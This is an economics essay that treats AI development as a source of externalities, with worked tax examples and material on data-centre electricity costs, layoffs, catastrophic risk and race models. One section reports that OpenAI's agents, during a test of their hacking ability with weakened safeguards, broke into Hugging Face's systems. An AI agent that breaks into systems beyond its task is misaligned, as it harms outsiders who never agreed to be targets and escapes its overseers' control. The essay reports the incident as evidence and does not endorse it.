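# Externalities from unregulated AI development and the comparison with unregulated markets

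## What is an externality, and why do unregulated markets leave it uncorrected?

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who did not choose the activity and who neither pay nor receive anything for it. The standard example is factory smoke. The factory's owner sets prices that cover coal, wages and machinery, but not the extra washing and damaged walls that the neighbours pay for because of the smoke. Economists have used the idea for about a century to explain how a market can serve its buyers and sellers well and still leave the public worse off. In the 2020s, some economists, lawyers and heads of AI companies have applied it to AI development.

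The case for treating AI development as a source of externalities is that companies gain from speed, because the first to release a capable system wins customers and investment, while people outside the company bear part of the resulting harm, such as damage from a cyberattack that a poorly safeguarded model made easier. Companies therefore go faster, or take less care, than would be best for everyone counted together. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) makes a similar argument that, without liability for harm, firms race to market because they gain the advantage of being first and escape the loss if the invention proves dangerous. Bryan and Teodoridis are not enthusiasts for regulation, and most of their essay is about how it goes wrong.

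### Who draws the comparison

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared AI with fossil fuels in a December 2021 webcast. According to Nextgov's *Economist Calls for Deeper Examination of AI's Risks*, he said that innovation brings "a lot of externalities" and that leaving the matter to the market was not a solution. His example was the oil and gas industry, which had known for decades that its products were changing the climate. At the time, he was worried about automation, workplace surveillance and the power of a handful of AI companies rather than catastrophe.

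By September 2026, a columnist in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, had extended the comparison to frontier AI. The columnist cited Arthur Cecil Pigou, the British economist who first analysed factory smoke in this way, and argued that frontier AI has the same problem on a far larger scale, with the harm possibly falling on humanity as a whole. The column was a response to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models, wrote there that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. In a race to the bottom, each firm lowers its safety because its rivals do, though all would prefer a higher standard. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to nearly everything about Amodei as the person to set the pace, but agreed outright with that sentence. The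 diagnosis therefore has support well beyond the companies that might profit from it, though that support doesn't prove it right.

Economists have also put the claim into mathematics. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company that decides how much capable AI to deploy, and how much to spend on defence, when AI brings a risk of security breaches. The company looks only at its own profit, π. A planner who cared about everyone would maximise

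W = π − e·p·L

where p is the probability of a breach, L is the loss it causes and e scales the part that lands on outsiders. With e at zero, the planner and the company want the same thing. With e above zero, the planner never deploys more AI than the company would and may deploy less. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology as it spreads across many industries, and there too firms adopt it inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage. Both results rest on the assumption that outsiders bear part of the loss. How large a part is a question of fact, and algebra can't settle it.

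In this comparison, an activity is "unregulated" when no rule targets the harm in question. Contract, fraud and company law still bind AI developers, as they do other businesses. Among the early American AI laws that Bryan and Teodoridis list, California's 2018 act dealt with undisclosed bots in sales and elections, an Illinois act of 2019 with consent to AI-scored job interviews, and New York's Local Law 144 with bias in hiring software. A developer could have obeyed all three and still faced no rule about a model that helps someone build a weapon. Whether AI is regulated therefore depends on the harm and the country.

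### Private cost and social cost

In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou distinguished an investment's yield to the investor, which he called the private net product, from its yield to society, the social net product. Economists now more often speak of private cost, which is what an activity costs the person doing it, and social cost, which is what it costs everyone combined. Pigou observed that industrialists are interested only in the private net product. Self-interest tends to steer money to its best use only when the private and social net products are equal. When they differ, intervention may make the country richer.

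An externality arises when one person, while serving a paying customer, incidentally helps or hurts somebody else, and no one can practicably collect payment for the help or enforce compensation for the harm. Pigou's examples include rabbits from a game preserve that overrun the neighbour's land, motor cars that wear out the roads, and smoke that damages buildings and vegetables and forces a whole town to buy more artificial light. The sale of drink makes extra policemen and prisons necessary, and Pigou, following Bernard Shaw, wanted to charge their cost to the trade. The idea of an externality is Pigou's, although, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out, he never used the word.

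Ordinary markets do not close this gap because neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to count the harm to the neighbour. The buyer compares the price with what the product is worth to her, and the seller compares it with what the product costs him. A conscientious seller who did count the harm would have to charge more than his rivals. More competition does not help either, since it drives prices down towards private cost, which is too low when social cost is higher.

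### A worked example

Suppose demand for a product follows P = 100 − Q, so the tenth unit is worth 90 to its buyer and the eightieth is worth 20. Each unit has a private cost of 20 to make and causes 30 of harm to outsiders, so its social cost is 50.

Competition brings the price down to 20. Buyers take every unit worth at least 20 to them, so companies sell 80 units. The eightieth unit is worth 20 to its buyer but costs society 50, a net loss of 30. The sixtieth is worth 40 and also costs 50, a loss of 10. The best quantity is 50, because the fiftieth unit is worth as much to its buyer as it costs society. Beyond that, the loss on each unit rises evenly from 0 to 30, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 30 × 30 = 450.

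A tax of 30 a unit removes that loss. The companies' cost rises to 50, the price rises with it, and buyers purchase 50 units. This is called a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm that one more unit does to others. It internalises the externality, meaning that whoever causes the cost now bears it and so considers it when deciding. The table compares this tax with some alternatives. Consumer surplus is what buyers gain from the product beyond what they pay, and the net benefit is consumer surplus plus tax revenue minus harm.

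| Policy | Units sold | Consumer surplus | Tax revenue | Harm to outsiders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Tax of 30 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Tax of 60 | 20 | 200 | 1,200 | 600 | 800 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best quantity is 50 units, even though outsiders still suffer 1,500 of harm, because the product's benefits outweigh that harm. With these numbers, a ban is worse than leaving the market alone, and a tax at twice the right level is exactly as bad as no tax. If each unit did 40 of harm, a ban and an untaxed market would tie. At 80 or more, the social cost of each unit would be at least 100, no unit would be worth making, and a ban would be right. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which of these cases it resembles.

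With a Pigouvian tax, buyers pay 50 where they used to pay 20. Faivre and Cen argue that the higher price, which critics often hold against such taxes, is frequently how they work, because it persuades people to buy less. They also warn that although the tax corrects the quantity, the revenue doesn't compensate the victims unless the law directs it to them. This seems to me the more serious concern for the people harmed.

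The example has so far treated the harm per unit as fixed, but the claim about AI concerns care as well as speed. Suppose a company could cut the harm from 30 to 10 per unit by spending 5 more on each. Without a tax it has no reason to do so, and if it acted alone it would have to charge 25 while its rivals charged 20. A flat tax of 30 per unit would not change its choice, because it would owe the same tax either way. A tax on the harm itself would change it, because spending 5 would save the company 20 in tax. Social cost would then fall to 35 per unit, the best quantity would rise to 65, and the net benefit would rise from 1,250 to about 2,110.

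### Benefits, prices and shared resources

Spillovers can also be good. Pigou's examples include the lighthouse, which guides ships "on which no toll could be conveniently levied", and scientific research, which he ranked as the most important. Markets supply too little of these for the same reason they supply too much smoke. In *The AI road not taken*, Acemoglu applies this to innovation, where much of the benefit goes to people other than the innovator, who does not take it into account. He concludes that the market may select the wrong technologies, such as surveillance tools that governments are eager to buy but whose harm to liberty goes uncounted.

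This complicates the case against AI developers, because one research programme can produce both benefits and harms. If each unit in the example also gave outsiders a benefit of 10, the net harm per unit would be 20, the right tax would be 20 and the best quantity would be 60. Bryan and Teodoridis say the regulator must encourage research because later inventors benefit from it, and discourage work on harmful technology, without knowing the size of either effect.

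Some losses to bystanders are not externalities in the sense that matters for efficiency. When railways took trade from canals, and electric light from gas, the old owners lost money, and some writers wanted to count that loss as a social cost of the new technology. Pigou called this a "somewhat specious fallacy". Customers gain whatever the old producers lose through a lower price. Pigou approvingly quoted a 1910 ruling in which the British Board of Trade overrode the town of Ardrossan, whose objection would have blocked an electric lighting scheme. Economists now call an effect that works only through prices or wages a pecuniary externality, and do not treat it as a market failure in itself.

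Arguments about AI can easily blur the distinction between true externalities and pecuniary effects. *AI's Tax on Society* (Solove, 2026), by a law professor, lists burdens that AI companies push onto the public, including higher utility prices, displaced workers, deepfakes, and the hours that schools and journals spend on machine-written submissions. The deepfakes and lost hours are true externalities. Higher prices and lost wages are largely pecuniary effects. For example, a translator whose clients switch to a cheaper AI service loses what those clients save. That loss may be cruel and may justify public help, but it doesn't show that the country has too much machine translation.

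Shared resources also give rise to externalities. Each boat that takes fish from a common fishery leaves fewer for the others, but each skipper counts only his own catch. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) applies this reasoning to a population's ability to check what AI systems produce. Someone who hands a task to AI may count the loss of her own skill, but not the loss to everyone who relied on people who could spot mistakes. The paper models this effect theoretically and does not measure it. People may also free-ride on the upkeep of a shared resource, enjoying the benefit while leaving others to pay for it. For example, every shipowner wants a lighthouse but would rather the others built it.

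### Could the parties simply bargain?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase attacked the whole approach that economists had taken from Pigou. He argued that harm is reciprocal, because sparing the neighbours a factory's smoke harms the factory and its customers. The aim should be to avoid "the more serious harm", a phrase from the passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023).

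Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, at a dollar a ton, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays that $3 and keeps the third steer only if it earns him more. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, and he forgoes that money if he keeps it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so the herd ends up the same size, and the law determines who pays whom. Economists later called this result the Coase theorem.

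The same kind of bargain could replace the tax in the example above. The sixtieth unit leaves its buyer 20 better off and outsiders 30 worse off, so the outsiders could pay the buyer 25 to forgo it and both sides would gain. At the fiftieth unit the buyer's gain is also 30, so no payment would leave both sides better off. Bargaining would therefore stop at 50 units, the same quantity as under the tax.

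Private bargaining would correct an externality only under certain conditions. The parties must know who holds which right, since nobody can buy or sell a right that the law has not defined. Bargaining must also cost little, which in practice means there must be few parties. Coase himself called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic", because people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps it. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* notes that economists embraced the first four sections of his article, which fill seven and a half of its forty-four pages, and showed less interest in the rest.

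AI development falls far short of these conditions. A dangerous model might harm millions of people or more. They cannot know beforehand which of them will be harmed, and each could leave it to others to pay. Coase expected government rules to be most useful in cases like smoke, where many people are involved, but he did not think a failed market was enough to justify them. Officials are fallible and open to political pressure, rules cost money to run, and he thought doing nothing would commonly be cheaper. Anyone who wants to regulate AI on these grounds has to show that the remedy would cost less than the harm it prevents.

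### The families of remedy

Governments and companies have a handful of ways to correct an externality:

- A tax charges for each unit of harm. Popa-Wyatt (2026), in *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification*, cites tobacco taxes, carbon pricing and sugar levies as precedents, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests data-centre electricity or computation as things to tax in AI.
- A tradable permit gives its holder the right to cause a fixed amount of harm, and firms buy and sell such permits under a total cap.
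- Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay the victims afterwards.
- A rule says what companies must or must not do, such as fit a device that traps smoke.
- An agreement commits rival companies, or rival states, to restraint that none of them would adopt alone.

Bryan and Teodoridis say that bans, market withdrawals and liability can all in principle align private incentives with the public good, and that how well each works depends on what the regulator knows at the time about the technology's risks and benefits.

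## Which costs of AI development fall on people outside the companies?

Choosing among those remedies requires knowing which harms are externalities. Faivre and Cen give a useful starting list: electricity and water use, emissions and hardware waste, job loss, false information, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, and catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm too large for the developer to compensate, up to human extinction. The list is generous, since they sometimes count a cost partly because it falls unevenly or far from the people who use AI, which the definition of an externality does not require. The relevant questions are who causes the harm, who bears it, whether a contract or a price already covers it, and how large it is.

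Higher electricity bills are the cost with the best figures, but under these tests they are largely a pecuniary effect. There are few or no figures for the harms that best fit the definition of an externality.

### Electricity bills

A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills in several ways. It adds demand, which raises the wholesale price of power for every buyer. It may need new transmission lines, whose cost regulators spread across all customers. A utility may also build for a data centre that ends up using less power than forecast, and Faivre and Cen point out that regulators may let the utility recover that cost from its other customers.

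When the wholesale price of electricity rises, households lose roughly what power station owners gain. But a new transmission line uses up steel, land and labour. If a data centre's charges don't cover the cost of the line, the result is a true externality, because other customers are paying for resources that the data centre consumes.

The usual example is AEP Ohio, a utility whose rates rose in June 2025, adding about $27 to an average monthly bill, according to Axios' *How data centers impact Ohio's electricity prices* (2025). OAIMA's *AEP Ohio Says Cost of Electricity Will Increase Starting in June* (2025) quotes an AEP Ohio vice-president who warned in April that supply was not keeping up with demand, "especially from data center customers". AEP Ohio buys power from generators and passes the cost on, so the increase began in the market run by PJM, the grid operator for Ohio and many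 other states.

PJM holds auctions in which it pays generators to be available when they are needed. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day in the year to May 2025 to $269.92 in the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). Data centres were one of several causes. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, attributes about half of the increase to growth in demand and the rest to changes to the market's design, power plant closures, lower ratings for fossil-fuel plants and other limits on supply. If the same split carried through to the bill in Ohio, data centres would account for at most about $13.50 of the $27.

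AEP Ohio's bills have since risen for other reasons too. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *AEP Ohio Wants to Raise Your Electric Bill* describes an April 2026 settlement that raised the utility's base distribution revenue by $11 million, instead of the $97 million it had requested. The company presented the result as a bill reduction by applying tax credits it already owed customers. Most households still faced a net increase, because the regulator had approved higher transmission charges two weeks earlier.

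Joe Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, told Utility Dive that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four of these auctions. For the auction covering the year from June 2028, he put their share at $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion. "This is a cost being imposed on all customers in the PJM footprint," he said in Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*.

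Bowring is right about who pays, but the money goes to generators, including the owners of plants that were already running. In most markets, a high price attracts new suppliers and then falls, but the New Jersey investigation found that constraints outside the market slow the construction of new plants, while uncertainty about future demand and market rules deters investors. As a result, the price has stayed above $320 in each of the three auctions since the jump. A transfer this large may well justify government action on grounds of fairness, but it doesn't show that society is using too much electricity for AI.

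Spare generating capacity is a shared resource, like the fishery in the previous section. When a household loses power in a shortage, its loss is not matched by a gain to any generator. PJM (2025) raised its forecast of peak demand for 2027/28 by about 5,250 megawatts from the previous year's forecast, and attributed nearly 5,100 of them to data centres. It still expected the system to come very close to its reliability standard, so the added risk of blackouts looks modest for now.

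### Have data centres raised bills overall?

Data centres may have lowered household electricity rates in the United States over the decade to 2024. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity reduced average household rates by about 0.4%. They also estimated that data-centre growth between 2019 and 2024 left the average household's rates 6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

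A new data centre can lower what other customers pay for power because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of 1,000, sells 100 units of power and spends 5 on fuel for each, so it must charge 15 a unit. If a data centre buys another 25 units and the existing plants and wires can supply them, the fixed cost per unit falls from 10 to 8 and the charge falls to 13. The charge rises instead once the grid has no spare capacity and each extra unit requires expensive new equipment.

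Comparing states by data-centre growth alone would mislead, since developers may pick states where they expect power to stay cheap. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. They argue that the plan influenced where data centres went but, after allowing for population and economic output, was otherwise unrelated to electricity prices. This is open to doubt because highways also attract warehouses and factories, whose demand could lower average rates in the same way. The statistical link between highways and data centres is also fairly weak, although the study used a test designed for weak links.

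Other estimates are less favourable to data centres, though none is dramatic:

- E3's report describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small increase in retail rates, on average, after the first data centre arrived in a subset of US counties. It also notes that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found no general link between growing demand and large rate increases, except in PJM's region.
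- Ryu and Hiatt found that the first data centre at a point on the grid raised the congestion part of the local wholesale price by $2.30 per megawatt-hour in its first year, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. That is under a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.
- *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review, concludes that average prices largely tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then outran it in 2025, for a range of regional reasons rather than growing demand alone.

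Faivre and Cen cite reports of electricity prices rising 267% in five years. But average American rates rose by about 5.2% a year between 2021 and 2024, according to the figures Watten and colleagues use, so the 267% increase does not describe the typical American bill.

Data centres may raise household electricity bills further in future. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if developers built all 371 announced Texas data-centre projects by 2030, which together would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts. In their main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in the peak season (May to October). A home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more each month in that season, with about $11.20 coming from higher wholesale prices and $5.20 from transmission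 charges.

Only the $5.20 might be a true externality by the test used here, and even that depends on the rules for sharing costs. If data centres paid no part of the shared transmission charge, the household increase would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64. If developers could put gas plants beside the data centres, it would be 0.92. The estimate also varies with the weather, from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across the five years of weather data that Zhou and colleagues tried. It also assumes that every announced project goes ahead. With only a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase falls from 1.12 cents to 0.67, so even a much smaller boom would have a noticeable effect.

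Regulators can keep transmission costs off household bills, and so far they seem to have done so fairly well. Data centres usually pay separate rates meant to reflect the cost of serving them (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). E3's earlier study of Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, found no evidence that costs had shifted to households, but the state's legislative auditors warned in 2024 that household bills could rise if the rate design did not change. Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it. Big technology companies promised the White House in March 2026 that they would pay their own way, but the promise has no enforcement mechanism (Latitude Media, *Studies say data centers don't raise rates. Does it matter?*).

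### Water and emissions

Data centres often cool their servers with the same drinking water that households use. Water companies generally charge for pipes and treatment but little or nothing for the water itself. In a dry area, a data centre can therefore deplete a scarce supply without paying for what its neighbours lose. Faivre and Cen cite accounts of falling water pressure and interrupted supply in towns that host data centres. These harms are externalities, although farms and golf courses that pay the same low price cause the same kind of harm. No single national figure can usefully measure the harm, because the effect of using a litre of water depends on how scarce water is locally.

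Carbon emissions and air pollution are the costs most like Pigou's factory smoke, and none of the household bills discussed above includes them. In the version of the model where new gas plants lower the Texas estimate, developers build 26.9 gigawatts of gas generation at 44 of the 51 places where data centres connect to the grid. Household bills then rise by less, but the plants' emissions still harm people downwind and people affected by climate change. Where a carbon price or pollution charge exists, it already covers some of this damage, and Faivre and Cen warn against charging for it twice.

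### Break-ins during a company's own tests

The harms described so far come from AI's use of electricity and water, but testing AI can also harm other companies directly. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers.

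According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It published its report on 26 August, alongside reports from two outside research groups, METR and Redwood.

This is an unusually clear externality. OpenAI chose to run the test and stood to learn from it. Hugging Face did not agree to be a target, and the work of finding and repairing the intrusion would have fallen on it first. If OpenAI repaid those costs in full, it internalised the loss after the fact. But Hugging Face could easily have never learned whom to claim from, because for four days after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI had not connected the attack with its own systems.

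The damage seems to have been limited. A Harvard economist cited the case in Business Standard to argue for international cooperation on AI safety, but accepted that the models had done no serious harm. The economist also accepted that the test was unrepresentative, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards. The breach is good evidence that AI development can harm outsiders, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much harm is typical.

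### Misuse, errors and loss of privacy

More often, a customer causes the harm directly. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers has committed a crime, and the hospital has no contract with either the criminal or the developer. Faivre and Cen count the direct losses from such attacks, the legal costs, and the money that potential victims spend on insurance and better defences. A hospital that is never attacked may still pay more for security every year because attacks have become cheaper to mount, and no record of incidents will include that cost.

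Only the additional harm caused by an AI model counts as a cost of its misuse. The model added nothing if the criminal would have managed equally well with older tools, but most of the loss is additional if it enabled someone to write an attack they could not have written otherwise. Investigators rarely know what would have happened without the model, so they can rarely separate these cases. The Business Standard column treats convincing deepfakes and campaigns to manipulate voters as already possible with AI, and the use of AI to develop biological weapons or new toxins as still to come. Estimates of misuse often fail to distinguish between current and future harms.

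Faivre and Cen's entries on false information, discrimination and privacy similarly need to be split between harms to customers and harms to outsiders. A subscriber who acts on a chatbot's false answer has bought a defective product from the developer, so she can complain, cancel or perhaps sue. The externality is the harm to people outside that sale, such as a journal editor who spends an afternoon checking invented references. A job applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects is also an outsider, because the contract is between the employer and the software company. So is a person whose private details a model reveals after training on them. Discrimination and privacy law cover part of these losses, but Faivre and Cen doubt that a tax suits harms that violate people's rights, since paying a fee does not make the violation acceptable.

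### Shared failures and catastrophe

When many institutions rely on the same model, they may all fail at once. Suppose ten banks each use a different system to screen payments, and each system fails independently on 1% of days. An average of 0.1 banks are down each day, and the chance that all ten fail together is negligible. If all ten switch to one system that also fails on 1% of days, the average is still 0.1, but every failure now stops all ten, and customers can no longer move their payments to another bank.

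Each bank's contract with its supplier may cover the bank's own losses, but probably not those of the shops and employees who depended on an alternative being available. A bank that chooses the best system on the market has no reason to consider how its choice affects the variety of systems in use. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the harm is a forecast that depends on how many institutions share a model and how quickly they could manage without it.

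Catastrophic risk fits the definition of an externality better than anything else on the list. A catastrophe would harm almost everyone alive and, if the harm were permanent, people not yet born, who cannot sign a contract or sue. The developer's owners and staff would suffer too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

The size of the extinction risk is hard to estimate. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction amounts to an expected loss of 800,000 lives, and a 1 in 100 chance to 80 million. There is no record of past extinctions caused by AI to help choose between those probabilities. Faivre and Cen call the estimates "inherently speculative" and add that the possibility alone imposes a cost through fear and through society's response to it. This second point is weaker, because people may fear a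 harmless technology, and a developer should not have to pay for alarm that someone else has spread. The reasonable precautions that governments and companies take against a real danger are a better example of an external cost.

### Lost jobs

A company that replaces a worker with AI can leave her much poorer, but her lost wage is a pecuniary effect, like the losses of Pigou's canal owners. Faivre and Cen likewise say that the substitution is "not itself an externality".

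Payroll tax, though, can make it profitable for a company to replace a worker with AI even when the switch causes an overall loss. Suppose a worker costs her employer 100, of which 15 is payroll tax, and the remaining 85 is just enough to make the job worthwhile to her. An AI service that does the same work costs 90. If the company switches, it saves 10 and the government loses 15, a combined loss of 5, while the worker is no better or worse off. Faivre and Cen call this kind of loss a fiscal spillover. It results as much from how governments tax labour as from AI.

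*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) claims that layoffs also harm other companies, because laid-off workers spend less. The company that lays them off keeps all the savings, but the lost sales are spread across many companies.

In their model, N identical companies decide what fraction of their tasks to automate. Each task costs w in wages or c with AI, so automation saves s = w − c. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on what the sector sells, and new jobs or benefits replace a fraction η of the wages they lose. Each automated task therefore costs the sector

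ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in spending. The companies share the sector's revenue equally, so the one that automates loses only ℓ/N. Automation also becomes harder as a company does more of it, at a rate k. Each company automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the fraction that would maximise their combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k.

In an illustrative case, the wage is 100, the cost of AI is 30, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3, k is 100 and there are seven companies. Automating a task saves a company 70 and destroys 35 of spending, of which that company loses only 5. Each company therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. With a very large number of companies, the figure rises to 70%, twice the rate that would earn them the most. Foreseeing the lost spending doesn't change the outcome, because automating to this extent is each company's best choice whatever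 the others do. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of spending. The doubling depends on the values chosen here and is not an estimate for any real industry.

The argument depends heavily on η, the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, the externality disappears. If they move to better-paid work, the externality reverses and companies automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the harmful case, in which workers recover only part of their income, is the likely one, because workers displaced in the past have had large and lasting losses of earnings.

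A more basic objection is that the harm in the basic model occurs through lower prices. Every company produces the same amount whether people or AI do the work, so when spending falls, the goods still sell, but at lower prices. Rival companies lose revenue and their customers pay less, which is a pecuniary effect. The measured loss is the money income lost by workers and owners, and it leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede part of this when they extend the model to more productive AI, saying that their measure understates the real gains in consumption.

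Falling demand does damage when prices and wages adjust too slowly, leaving factories idle and people unable to find work. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) include this slow adjustment in their model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. They also find that each company ignores how its automation affects other companies' sales, which can cause a slump. But if the central bank cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom, and in the medium run workers consume more than before. The central bank's ability to do this is limited, because automation initially worsens the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment, and later the interest rate needed for full employment may fall below zero, a level the central bank cannot easily reach. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour to help, and say they are not predicting a slump.

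The demand externality therefore arises only when governments and central banks fail to keep spending up. Falling profits in an industry with many competitors and mass layoffs would be evidence for it. Companies laid off more than 100,000 technology workers in 2025 and cited AI in more than half the cases, but layoffs alone are not enough evidence, because ordinary cost-cutting could also explain them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural vulnerability rather than an active crisis, which seems fair.

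### Unpaid use of creative work

Faivre and Cen also count the unpaid use of books, pictures and other creative work to train AI, which they hold harms creators even where courts find it lawful. Their argument is incomplete, because whether the use is an uncompensated cost depends on who owns the right to it. A developer that trains on books has taken something without paying if authors have a right to refuse. Otherwise, it has used something that the law leaves open to everyone, much as a novelist learns from other novels. American courts have not settled the question. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, so it needed no permission, and artists have brought a separate case against Stability AI.

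Even if the courts settle who holds the right, Coase's other condition, cheap bargaining, would not be met. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that text has too many owners for a developer to negotiate with each one.

Competition from AI-generated work is a separate complaint. The income an illustrator loses to an image generator is another pecuniary effect. The public could still lose if lower incomes led people to create less, since new work, like research, also benefits people who never pay for it. Faivre and Cen raise this possibility, but measuring it would require estimating how much more people would otherwise have created.

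### How the harms rank

The table lists harms by how well they fit the definition, starting with the best fit. Among harms that fit about equally well, the better-measured ones come first.

| Harm | Fit with the definition | How well measured | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions and air pollution | Strong, unless a charge already covers them | Fairly well for power plants, poorly for AI's share | Observed |
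| Break-ins during developers' tests | Strong, unless the developer repays the victim | Events documented, costs mostly unknown | Observed |
| Misuse by customers | Strong for the harm that AI adds | Poorly | Observed for deepfakes, forecast for biological weapons |
| Discrimination, privacy loss and false information | Strong when the victim is not the customer | Poorly | Observed |
| Shared failures | Strong for losses that no contract covers | Hardly at all | Forecast |
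| Catastrophic risk | Strong | Hardly at all | Forecast |
| Transmission costs and blackout risk | Partial, depending on what data centres pay | Fairly well, mainly through models | Mostly forecast |
| Water shortages near data centres | Partial, depending on the price of water | Poorly, and only locally | Observed in some places |
| Lost demand after layoffs | Conditional on unemployment that policy fails to prevent | In theory only | Forecast |
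| Unpaid use of creative work | Depends on who holds the right | Poorly | Use observed, loss disputed |
| Higher wholesale electricity prices | Weak, because generators gain what buyers lose | Well | Observed in PJM, forecast in Texas |
| Lost wages | Weak, apart from lost tax revenue | Moderately, though AI's share is uncertain | Observed |

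## Why would a race make developers less careful than they want to be?

AI developers would suffer in a disaster too, and some of their leaders say they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked if he would advocate a pause that every competitor joined, and he answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange. An executive loses nothing by saying such things, but even one who means them may keep racing, because a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

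Competition leads each company to take less care than the companies would choose if they decided together, and this difference is the racing gap. There is also an externality gap, because even the level of care they chose together would fall short of what is best for everyone. Forming a cartel would not close this second gap, since a cartel has no reason to count harm to outsiders.

### A simple contest

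The following contest is an illustration, with rules chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each of n companies picks a speed x between 0 and 1. Its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total speed. The winner's system fails disastrously with a probability equal to the winner's speed, and a safe win pays 1. Company i therefore expects

xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Going a little faster improves a company's chance of winning but makes the win more likely to end in disaster. When every company balances these two effects, all of them choose

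x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

A company with no rivals would go as slowly as it could. With two companies, the speed and the risk of disaster are both 33%. With five, they are both 44%, and they approach 50% as the number of companies grows.

Each company expects a payoff of 0.33, and would expect 0.45 if both went at a speed of 0.10. But if one keeps to 0.10, the other does best by speeding up to 0.23, which raises its own payoff to 0.54 and cuts the slower company's to 0.27. The slower company then does best by speeding up to 0.30, and the two keep adjusting until each expects 0.33 again, even though neither is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

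A prize that one company takes from another is only a transfer between them, like the trade that railways took from canals. The net loss comes from the extra risk each company takes to win the prize.

Going slowly has no downside in this version, so the companies together would want the same speed as the public. To show the externality, suppose an earlier arrival is more valuable, so that a safe win at speed x is worth 1 + 2x. Two rivals now choose a speed of 50%, while together they would choose 25%. If a failure also harms outsiders by 0.6, the best speed for everyone is 10%. Outsiders may also benefit from AI, and if they gain as much from a safe system as the companies do, the best speed rises to 17.5%. An agreement between the companies would only slow them to 25%, even if they kept it fully.

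### How much rivals know about each other

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. As Emery, Park and Trager describe it in a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is c − s. The team with the best performance always wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for every team.

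Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, both know this, and each cares only about its own safe win. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, its performance would be 0.1, and the weaker team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.4. To be sure of winning, the stronger team must lower its safety level to 0.2, so that the weaker team can't win even with no safety. The risk of disaster is then 80%. If the stronger team's lead were 0.6 instead of 0.2, it could be sure of winning with a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would be 40%.

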